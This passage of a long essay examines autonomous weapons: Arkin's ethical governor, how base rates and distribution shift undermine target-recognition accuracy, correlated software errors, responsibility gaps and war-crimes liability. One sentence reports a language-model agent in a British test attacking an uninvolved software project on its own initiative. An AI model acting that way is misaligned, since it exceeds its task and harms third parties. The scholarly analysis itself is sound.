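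The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the best-known version of their argument, which he restated in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at, whereas a soldier who waits may die. It feels no anger and takes no revenge. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors eventually and to combine information from more sources than a person could. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's own systems showed it climbing.

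Arkin argues that military robots need only obey the law of war better than soldiers do, not perfectly. He acknowledged in 2017 that ethical software for the battlefield was probably a decade or two away.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had already built a prototype with US Army funding and run it in simulation. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and can veto the proposal at several points:

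1. The robot's sensors must label the target with enough certainty to pass a threshold that people set for the mission.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition on a stored list, which comes from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement.
3. At least one instruction from a human commander, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", must call for the attack.
4. The governor then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to civilians. If even that would do too much for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

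In one simulated mission, an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. It would have attacked by default, but the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on the list of protected cultural sites. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose where to release a 500-pound bomb so that it would spare both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi.

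The simulation supplied the governor with the identities of the convoy and the hospital. Arkin's team described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of the work. If a real camera misidentifies a bus as an army truck with high certainty, no prohibition applies and the governor allows the attack. The governor can therefore stop a robot from attacking something its sensors have labelled as protected, but it does much less to prevent attacks caused by misidentification. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US defence department intended to use the design.

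### How much risk is tolerable

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask how reliable such a weapon would have to be. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level rather than to survive every conceivable flood. The tolerance level is the degree of reliability required once costs, benefits and the distribution of danger have been weighed. Simpson and Müller set two conditions. An army that includes robots must pose a lower risk of unjustly killing a non-combatant on the enemy's side than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

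One objection is that this is unfair, because the attacker's soldiers escape danger while foreign civilians face a new one. Simpson and Müller reply that a dam also creates a new risk for the villagers below it, because it could burst. The villagers are still better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents. Simpson and Müller add that a single death cannot show whether a weapon meets the standard, just as one patient's hallucinations cannot show that a malaria drug is unsafe. Regulators would have to collect results from many uses and license each model.

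The dam analogy assumes that the floods would have happened anyway. If cheap robots make a government more willing to go to war, some of the civilians the robots endanger would otherwise have lived in peace. The number of attacks also matters, because r₂ covers the whole campaign. If a machine halves the mistakes per attack but lets an army attack three times as often, the risk rises by half. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, warns that efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

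Governments also use this argument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia as saying that these weapons have "big advantages" that can significantly reduce their negative impact under IHL. Russia gave no figures, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted states to choose their own forms of human control. Even if the advantages were real, Simpson and Müller's argument would not support Russia's position on restrictions, because they hold that governments have a duty to regulate how such weapons are designed and built. Russia's practice is also hard to reconcile with its statement. The Washington think tank CSIS concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone,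 the V2U, in combat and has kept deploying new versions despite civilian casualties.

### What the law requires a machine to recognise

Testers can measure part of distinction by showing a system ten thousand pictures of vehicles and counting its errors. But legal status is not always visible, since a civilian lorry looks the same after an army has loaded it with shells. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the claim that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding. His challenge is plausible at least for distinction, since a machine might reliably avoid attacking buses without understanding why it should.

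Proportionality is much harder to test. The value of destroying a bridge depends on whether a brigade is about to cross it, and may disappear within an hour if the brigade turns back. Testers also have no agreed list of right answers to compare the machine's decisions with. Arkin's governor used a table that rated a target's importance from 1 to 5 and set the civilian harm allowed at each level, from none at 1 up to "high" collateral damage at 5. These values were hypothetical, but in a real mission somebody would have to choose them beforehand, and the machine would apply them to circumstances that person had never seen.

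The law also protects people who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The governor had an instruction to hold fire when someone surrendered and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner, but something had to detect the surrender first. A crew that jumps out of a truck and runs may be giving up or looking for cover. A wounded man lying still can look like a sniper. Arkin's point about self-preservation is relevant because a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait and look again. However, a loitering munition with ten minutes of battery left cannot wait long, and it has no way to take a prisoner.

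### Why 98 percent can mean one in three

Even where accuracy can be measured, a good score may mislead. Suppose a weapon searches a region containing 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military. Its classifier flags 95 percent of the military vehicles as military, and only 2 percent of the civilian ones. Because civilian vehicles are far more numerous, it flags 1,980 of them and 950 military vehicles, so only about one flag in three is right.

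The figures in the table are invented for illustration. The classifier's error rates are the same throughout, except in the tanks-only search, where it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles because few of them look like tanks.

| Search | Military vehicles sought | Civilian vehicles | Correct flags | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
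| Whole region, any military vehicle | 1,000 | 99,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Whole region, tanks only | 200 | 99,000 | 190 | 99 | 66% |
| Area near the front, any military vehicle | 500 | 4,500 | 475 | 90 | 84% |
| Area most civilians have left, any military vehicle | 500 | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

People can therefore improve the results a great deal without changing the software, by choosing where the weapon searches and what it searches for. The drawback is that the weapon won't attack lawful targets elsewhere. The same calculation would apply to a soldier with the same error rates, although a soldier can often radio someone or follow a doubtful vehicle before shooting.

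Military planners already reason in this way. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an argument she heard for using imperfect algorithms in a war at sea. Once civilian ships have had time to leave an area, planners could treat everything still in it as hostile. The argument depends on the assumption that the civilians could leave and did. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

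### How accurate recognition is outside the test set

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. It correctly identified 96.8 percent of vehicles in new images from the two places where the training data came from, and 22.8 percent in images from three unfamiliar, more cluttered places. Guessing would have been right 2.5 percent of the time.

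The network had partly learned to identify vehicles by their surroundings. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained on the surroundings alone, a network could still name the missing vehicle in 75.6 percent of images from the familiar places. Showing only the vehicle raised accuracy in the new places to 30.8 percent. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. These figures are not rates of wrongful attack, because naming one of 40 civilian vehicle models is harder than telling a tank from a bus. But the shortcut also appears with military vehicles. On an older benchmark of ten types, the network scored 99 percent with the vehicles visible and 73 percent with them missing.

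In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors in conditions closer to those in the field. They used 3,316 video frames from sites in France and Norway, where snow, rain and trees partly hid tanks, cars and people. The best detector approached 30 percent on average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The detectors only had to find "persons" and "vehicles", without separating military vehicles from civilian ones. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial. None of these detectors had such training, so an army's own system should do better.

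The figures from combat mostly measure how often drones reach a target or how far away software can recognise one, not how often the target is the right one. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives hit rates for small attack drones of 10 to 20 percent under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software now recognises targets from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres.

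An automated weapon can recognise a target accurately and still miss it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) summarises reporting on a Russian drone that had no link to an operator and attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its software had picked out propane tanks, but the drone missed them, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby, so better recognition would not have prevented their deaths.

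Project Maven, the US programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, allows a rare comparison with people. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, although one member of its team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", as Kraus recounts. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Maven's first detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, but that on one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every analyst had missed. These are early results and the software has improved since, but Manson reported in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on US drones.

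Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths in Somalia counts against any confident claim that the software saved lives there, but Maven may not have caused the rise, because Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in the country in 2017.

No armed force has published how often autonomous weapons mistake civilian objects for military ones in combat, and there is no reliable figure for soldiers in comparable conditions. Without both figures, any claim that the weapons make this mistake more or less often than soldiers is a guess.

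### When every copy makes the same mistake

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors tend to happen together. Suppose that 100 soldiers each have an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a certain kind of van. On average one of them gets it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in a million. Now suppose that 100 munitions run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it makes all of them misjudge the van. The average is still one mistake, but the chance of 100 mistakes is now 1 percent.

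Shaya's results suggest how this might happen. When the training images left out a few vehicles at a given viewing angle, the network misclassified most images of those vehicles as other types it had been trained on. Every copy of the network would make the same errors. Buying from several manufacturers might not help much, since almost all the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested had been trained on the same public collection of images. Soldiers can also share errors, through a bad order or a false rumour, but some of them will usually doubt the order or rumour.

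Speed makes a shared error more dangerous because it leaves less time to notice it. If a patrol shoots at a van and finds a family inside, its commander can warn other patrols. A hundred munitions launched together may all strike before anyone has looked at the first wreck. Software is easier to correct afterwards than soldiers are, because one update can fix every copy.

An enemy will also look for such flaws. Anyone who captures a munition can try thousands of images on it until one fools it, and the same trick should then work on every other munition with the same software. Ordinary camouflage already makes identification harder. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes test photographs in which branches or netting leave vehicles easy to see but hide the details that distinguish similar types. However, CSIS reports that software can recognise some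 decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided its makers keep supplying new data from the front.

### What proof of accuracy would change

Suppose years of published trials showed that a certain munition, used in a certain kind of area, killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would. This would answer much of the case against it. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who had the munition might sometimes be obliged to use it. Anyone who still wanted to ban it would have to accept that more civilians would die under the ban.

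The trials would not determine how many civilian deaths are acceptable in attacking a target, or who should answer for the deaths that still occurred. They would also leave the enemy truck driver's complaint unanswered, because he never claimed that the munition had picked the wrong man. Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that the strongest form of this complaint requires us to see the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only an officer's means of killing, then what counts as respect for an enemy is largely a matter of convention. He thinks this convention is still enough to justify demanding a prohibition. But conventions change, and this one could change if autonomous weapons visibly spared civilians over a long period.

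## Whether anyone is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

However accurate loitering munitions become, one will sometimes hit a bus, and the passengers' families will want to know who is to blame. It might be nobody. The munition cannot deserve blame if it is not a moral agent, and everyone who built, bought or launched it may have taken proper care and never chosen to hit that bus. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes a serious wrong but it would be unfair to blame any person for it.

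### Causing, answering and deserving blame

The word "responsibility" covers several things. The officer who launched the munition is *causally* responsible for the deaths, but so is whoever fuelled it. She is *morally* responsible if her part in the deaths justifies other people in responding to her in certain ways, such as questioning or resenting her. She is *answerable* if the families may demand her reasons and perhaps an apology. She deserves *blame* only if she did wrong and has no good excuse. *Liability* is a legal matter. A court may punish her or make someone pay for the harm, sometimes even if that person was not at fault.

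Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel although she has it checked regularly. She does not deserve blame for the damage, because people deserve blame only for what they had enough control over. She may still owe someone an explanation, and her insurer may have to pay.

### From learning machines to killer robots

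The debate about machines began with this principle of control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, observed that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which the usual ways of assigning responsibility do not work. Later writers extended the worry to software that learns nothing in use but is too complex or opaque to predict, which matters for weapons because a munition's makers may train its software on a huge number of images and then freeze it before delivery.

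Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft, under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine understands the situation and has reasons for attacking, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or a wish to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

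1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible, unless they were negligent.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. An army may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 1 mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. The rules of war would also lose much of their force if prosecutors had no one to charge. Sparrow allows for accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for its casualties.

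If the programmers warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. The more the system learns for itself, the less its choices reflect the programmers' work. Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

Excusing the commander is harder, because an artillery officer is still responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders would influence its choice without determining it.

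Sparrow argues that punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that other people can take seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering. If engineers built one whose suffering mattered, armies would have to care about its death as they do about a soldier's, and would lose a main reason for sending it. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not control but who understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, but that would replace unfairness to the victims with unfairness to her.

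This argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. The loitering munition has no purposes of its own, so it is closer to Sparrow's artillery than to his vengeful aircraft. Agents built on language models are closer to what he imagined, because the model that attacked an uninvolved software project in the British test worked out for itself how to pursue its task. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) calls his picture of the weapon incoherent, because either the machine makes genuine decisions and can answer for them, or it carries out people's decisions and those people can answer for them. Child soldiers are a good reply, because a seven-year-old makes decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a seven-year-old has a rich mental life, and nobody has shown that targeting software has anything like it.

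### What the commander controls

Most critics attack premise 3, arguing that the officer knew the munition might hit the wrong thing and launched it anyway. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich developed this objection in 2019. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. By this test, the officer does not control whether the munition destroys this particular bus, because slightly different traffic might have led it elsewhere. But she does control whether a munition is searching for targets at all, with the risk that it will strike something it shouldn't.

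Himmelreich compares her to a killer who switches on a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

He also points out that three claims cannot all be true: that the officer had no control over the strike on this bus, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for this strike. Some philosophers define control more loosely and reject the first claim. Others reject the second, because they trace responsibility for a result back to an earlier choice and so don't require control over the result. Himmelreich rejects the third. He argues that she must answer for imposing the risk, not for this strike as such, and he thinks that this captures most of what people mean when they hold her responsible for the bus.

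The argument shows that the officer has something to explain, but Himmelreich accepts that it does not settle whether she deserves blame. He describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers into known danger to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander must answer for the decision, but whether he is to blame depends on what he knew and whether he was careless. The same is true of an officer who took a reasonable risk with a munition, so a narrower version of premise 3 still holds, namely that it would sometimes be unfair to *blame* her.

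Sven Nyholm defends human responsibility differently, arguing in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that a military robot never acts alone, because officers set its goals and can stop using it, and engineers update it when its performance disappoints them. He compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult supervising the child is responsible. To find the people responsible for what a robot does, Nyholm would ask who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works.

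His comparison suits a supervised weapon better than one that nobody can recall. The adult in the bank can intervene during the robbery, whereas the army can only decide not to launch another munition after this one has hit the bus. Nyholm concedes that a real gap could open if people lost control of a robot altogether. *Instrumental Robots* (2020) accepts that these machines act under supervision but denies that anyone collaborates with them. On this view, the officer is responsible because she uses the munition as an instrument. That seems a more natural description of launching a munition, and it does not require the officer and the machine to share a project.

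Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, considers the whole chain of command rather than the officer alone. The chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. He argues that if a weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors are responsible for what it does.

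### Many hands

Dividing responsibility among so many people creates the problem of many hands, in which a harm results from many people's work but none of them did enough, or knew enough, to deserve much blame. The strike on the bus may have depended on the contractors who labelled the training images, the engineers who set the threshold, the testers, the officials who bought the munition, the planner who drew the search area and the officer who launched it. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey article, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign to any person or collection of people and how much intuitively seems due. When many people contribute, their small shares of blame may add up to much less than so many deaths seem to warrant.

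Suppose that four teams each have a chance to notice a flaw in the software, that each misses one flaw in five, and that their misses are independent. Then 0.2^4, or 16 in every 10,000 flaws, will get past all four. If missing one in five is the accepted standard for such work, every team did its job properly. When one of those 16 flaws kills people, an investigator who looks for negligence may find none. (The figures are invented.)

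Nyholm admits that assigning responsibility is harder when the people involved are not all part of one shared effort, as with the owner of a self-driving car and the company that updates its software. Roos de Jong presses this point in a reply to him, *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019), which draws on the philosopher John Danaher to argue that command responsibility is difficult to impose on fragmented organisations. An army's software suppliers, for example, are outside its chain of command.

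This problem can arise without an autonomous weapon. In May 1999, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, which China rejected, intelligence officers had worked out the wrong location for a military supply office, and databases that should have protected the embassy still had its old address. The crew hit the target they were ordered to hit. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Sparrow imagines a similar case, in which a fighter pilot fires because software has marked an aircraft as hostile. A human makes the final decision, but if the mark was wrong, someone still has to ask who was responsible for it. An autonomous weapon also removes the person who pulls the trigger, who often gets the blame, fairly or not.

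One solution is to blame the organisation. Philosophers such as Christian List regard companies and armies as group agents with their own aims and procedures, which can deserve blame even when no single member does. If the four teams never compared their results because the army gave them no way to, the army would be at fault. In 2021 List suggested that some AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents, which would make premise 4 false. He proposed allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes roles only if their makers have engineered them to function as moral agents, or if someone has arranged to take on liability for them.

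The comparison is much more useful for understanding the army than the munition. Unlike a munition, an army can change its policies, pay compensation and send people who understand the families' complaint to speak to them.

### Whether somebody must always be to blame

Simpson and Müller reject premise 1 and would judge these weapons by how fairly they distribute risk. They argue that respect for the enemy does not require an individual to be responsible for every person killed in war. Even a dam built to a proper standard can burst in an extraordinary flood, and then there may be no one to blame.

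Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that there is no gap if people can trace a harm to someone. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process and thinks some forms of it may even be appropriate for some machines. But this does not fully answer Sparrow. People may have to accept that nobody is to blame for a landslide, but an army chooses to kill by a method that leaves nobody to blame, and premise 1 is an objection to that choice.

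Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), argue that such disagreements repeat an old dispute about responsibility, especially about how much "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude matter. This seems right. People who think responsibility is mainly about when resentment is appropriate will see a gap wherever resentment has no proper target, while those who care more about explanation and repair will see one only where nobody explains or repairs the harm.

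Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci had separated these concerns in 2021 by distinguishing four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* arises when nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when the people involved cannot understand or explain what the system did.
- A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their duties to prevent harm.

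Different measures address each of them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can make commanders more accountable, because the systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been opaque. A good record could help explain the strike on the bus, including to the public if the army released it. But if everyone had taken care, the record would not show anyone to be at fault.

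Maximilian Kiener suggested in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. A general who did nothing wrong could still tell the families of those killed that she will explain what happened and answer their questions. Kiener rejected the stronger proposal that a commander can accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a weapon does. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) has a related idea for medicine, in which people share the responsibility that an opaque system leaves unassigned. Such an offer means most when it comes from someone with authority over the weapon, and would insult the families if it came from a junior press officer.

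Even after an explanation and an apology, some relatives will want someone to suffer. Danaher (2016) used the term *retribution gap* for cases where people want to punish someone but no one deserves punishment. He warned that people might find scapegoats, and that manufacturers or users might encourage them to blame the robot. People might also lose trust in the law if their desire for punishment often went unsatisfied. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that wanting to punish someone does not justify doing so when no one is clearly to blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for this desire, as they might for an implicit bias.

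Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces a tragic choice, because she fails in a duty whichever she saves. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that they are not really tragic, by delegating them, or by making them and living with the psychological burden. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine can sometimes reduce this burden, but only if people accept that nobody will be responsible in the usual way.

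The strike on the bus does not fit this argument, because mistaking a bus for a truck does not resolve a conflict between duties. A decision about whether to destroy a rocket launcher next to an occupied house fits better. Having a machine make that decision might spare an officer some anguish, but the people in the house would lose the one person they could have asked to explain it.

### Whom people blame in experiments

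Kneer and Christen tested how people assign responsibility in a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the 307 who were native speakers and passed checks on attention and reading time. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, with separate questions about causal and moral responsibility.

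Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. These participants were willing to hold a machine morally responsible, which Sparrow had expected people to resist. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent the human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country, but less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. The average responsibility rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. In their 2023 draft, Kneer and Christen calculated that the study had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

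So when a machine replaced the pilot, people seem to have shifted some of his responsibility to the general. Kneer and Christen also write that participants partly excused the humans higher up, which is hard to reconcile with the general's higher rating. The shift fits Nyholm's and Himmelreich's views about who should answer for such a killing, but a survey cannot show that it is fair to the general. The study also used only one story, whose description of the AI encouraged readers to see it as a decision-maker.

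The wording used to describe a machine can affect how people assign responsibility for the harm it causes. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), participants read about a language model called "Dr. A.I." whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the model the grammatical subject of the actions, and the other presented it as an instrument. The events were identical, but participants assigned responsibility differently depending on the wording. An army spokesman who says that "the system selected the target" may therefore shift blame without saying anything false.

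Feier, Gogoll and Uhl measured punishment rather than opinions in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022). They found that superiors escaped more punishment when they delegated a task to a machine than when they delegated it to a person. The ratings of General Smith point the other way, and the experiments differ too much to show why. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), participants never blamed property that can act for itself more than its owner, yet in several earlier studies people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision vignette*, Liu and Li (2026) compared the responses of 300 adults to three stories about AI-assisted legal decisions. The stories varied the AI's role, the human's authority and the opportunity to intervene all at once,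 so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one.

### Three ways to hit the bus

Suppose first that the error was *foreseeable*. Tests had shown that the munition mistakes about one bus in a thousand for an army truck. The officer knew this, so she chose roads that most civilians had left and cut the search to twenty minutes. She launched because trucks were carrying ammunition to an attack on a town. The munition still hit a bus. She owes the victims' families an explanation, because she chose to take the risk. If the risk was worth taking, nobody deserves blame, but that isn't because the munition was autonomous. The same would be true if a careful artillery officer's shell had gone astray.

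In a *reckless* version, the testers had warned that the munition misidentifies buses as trucks at dusk. The officer launched it at dusk over a commuter road, for two hours, without reading the warning, and her superior approved the plan without asking about it. Both deserve blame, even though neither could have known which bus the munition would hit. The killer with two captives did not know which of them would die either, and was still to blame. This case leaves no responsibility gap, although both officers would benefit if people blamed the machine.

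An *unforeseeable* error is one that no reasonable test or precaution would have revealed. Such errors are probably rarer than people will claim after an accident. Shaya's radar software did much worse in unfamiliar places. An officer who ignores this when sending a similar system somewhere new cannot call its errors unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which vehicle it would get wrong.

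But suppose the testers had covered places like this one thoroughly. The bus was standing in full daylight with children at its windows, and a flaw nobody could have expected made the software classify it as an army truck. A soldier who fired with the same clear view could not have made an honest mistake and would deserve severe blame. The munition deserves no blame, and nobody who built or launched it did anything comparably wrong. A culpability gap therefore remains, even if the army investigates, compensates the families and appoints a general to answer to them.

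Sparrow's test concerns what is typical of a weapon, so whether the gap supports his ban depends on how often such cases occur. If these cases made up most of the munition's wrongful killings, the munition would fail the test. If most of those killings resulted from poor testing or search areas that were too large, there would usually be someone to blame, provided the army had recorded who made those choices.

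## Who can be held liable in law

A court can hold a defendant liable for the strike on the bus without settling who deserves moral blame. The prosecutor or claimant must prove certain facts against that defendant, and those facts depend on the kind of case. A prosecutor can charge the officer who launched the munition, or her superiors. The passengers' state can bring a claim against the attacking state. The families can sue the company that built the weapon.

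### What a prosecutor must prove about the officer

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The prosecutor need not show that anyone died, but must show that the accused meant civilians to be the target. The statute's general mental standard, set by Article 30, is intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, the appeals judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga interpreted these words as requiring virtual certainty.

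The officer meant to destroy army trucks. Suppose she knew the invented error rate used earlier, which gave a two-hour mission about a 63 percent chance of at least one false match. That is an alarming risk but far from a certainty. If she ordered ten such missions, the chance of at least one false match would exceed 99.99 percent, and a court might find that she knew civilians would be hit. The prosecutor would still have to show that civilians were the object of an attack rather than its accidental victims. A separate crime covers launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but it also requires that the attacker know this, and the statute includes it only for international conflicts.

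The earlier UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard of fault. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and kill or seriously injure them. When the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, its judges held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. Someone is reckless if she knowingly takes an unjustified risk. On that standard, an officer could be guilty if she launched a munition over a commuter road at dusk, knowing that it misidentifies buses as trucks in that light.

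But the officer in the earlier example had not read the testers' warning. If she avoided reading it because she suspected what it contained, a court might treat her as having known. If she was just careless, she was negligent, which would not make her a war criminal under either standard.

Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 1995, the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb from near the limit of the rockets' range. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets from that distance, and relied partly on this when it concluded that he had attacked civilians. ICC judges took a similar approach in 2019 when they convicted the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda, accepting that an attack on a whole area could count as an attack on civilians if the attacker knew civilians were there. A prosecutor could make the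 same argument about a two-hour search over busy roads, although the munition, unlike Martić's rockets, was programmed to find trucks.

In 2021 the legal scholar Marta Bo examined how this crime applies to autonomous weapons. People who misuse such weapons will often be taking a risk rather than aiming at civilians, so the size of the gap in criminal law depends largely on whether risk-taking is enough for guilt. Bo also argues that programmers can be criminally responsible for risks they could foresee and control. A prosecutor would have to connect the programmers' work to a particular attack, perhaps years later, and show that they had the required state of mind. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* argues that the use of such weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere already shows a serious accountability gap in international criminal law.

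The gap also exists when people make the decisions. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. An army can prosecute its own soldiers for lesser offences, such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty, which may require only recklessness or serious negligence. However, the state that launched the attack then decides whether to hold a trial.

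### Commanders and a subordinate that cannot commit a crime

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she failed to exercise that control properly. The prosecutor has to prove three further things:

- The commander had effective control, which means that she was actually able to prevent or punish the crimes.
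- She knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that her forces were committing crimes or about to do so.
- She did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

The "should have known" standard is the most promising part for the families. It covers a general who never asked about the test results, whereas she would usually escape liability under Article 30. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a standard that is harder to meet, under which the commander must have had some information that put her on notice.

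Command responsibility requires that someone other than the commander committed a crime. The munition cannot intend anything, so when it hits the bus it commits no crime for her to prevent, and she cannot punish it. Some lawyers would treat the machine as a subordinate by analogy, but that would remove the requirement of another person's crime, which separates the doctrine from ordinary negligence. A general can still be liable for the officer's crime, but if the ICC does not treat the officer's recklessness as a crime, the general is not liable for failing to stop it.

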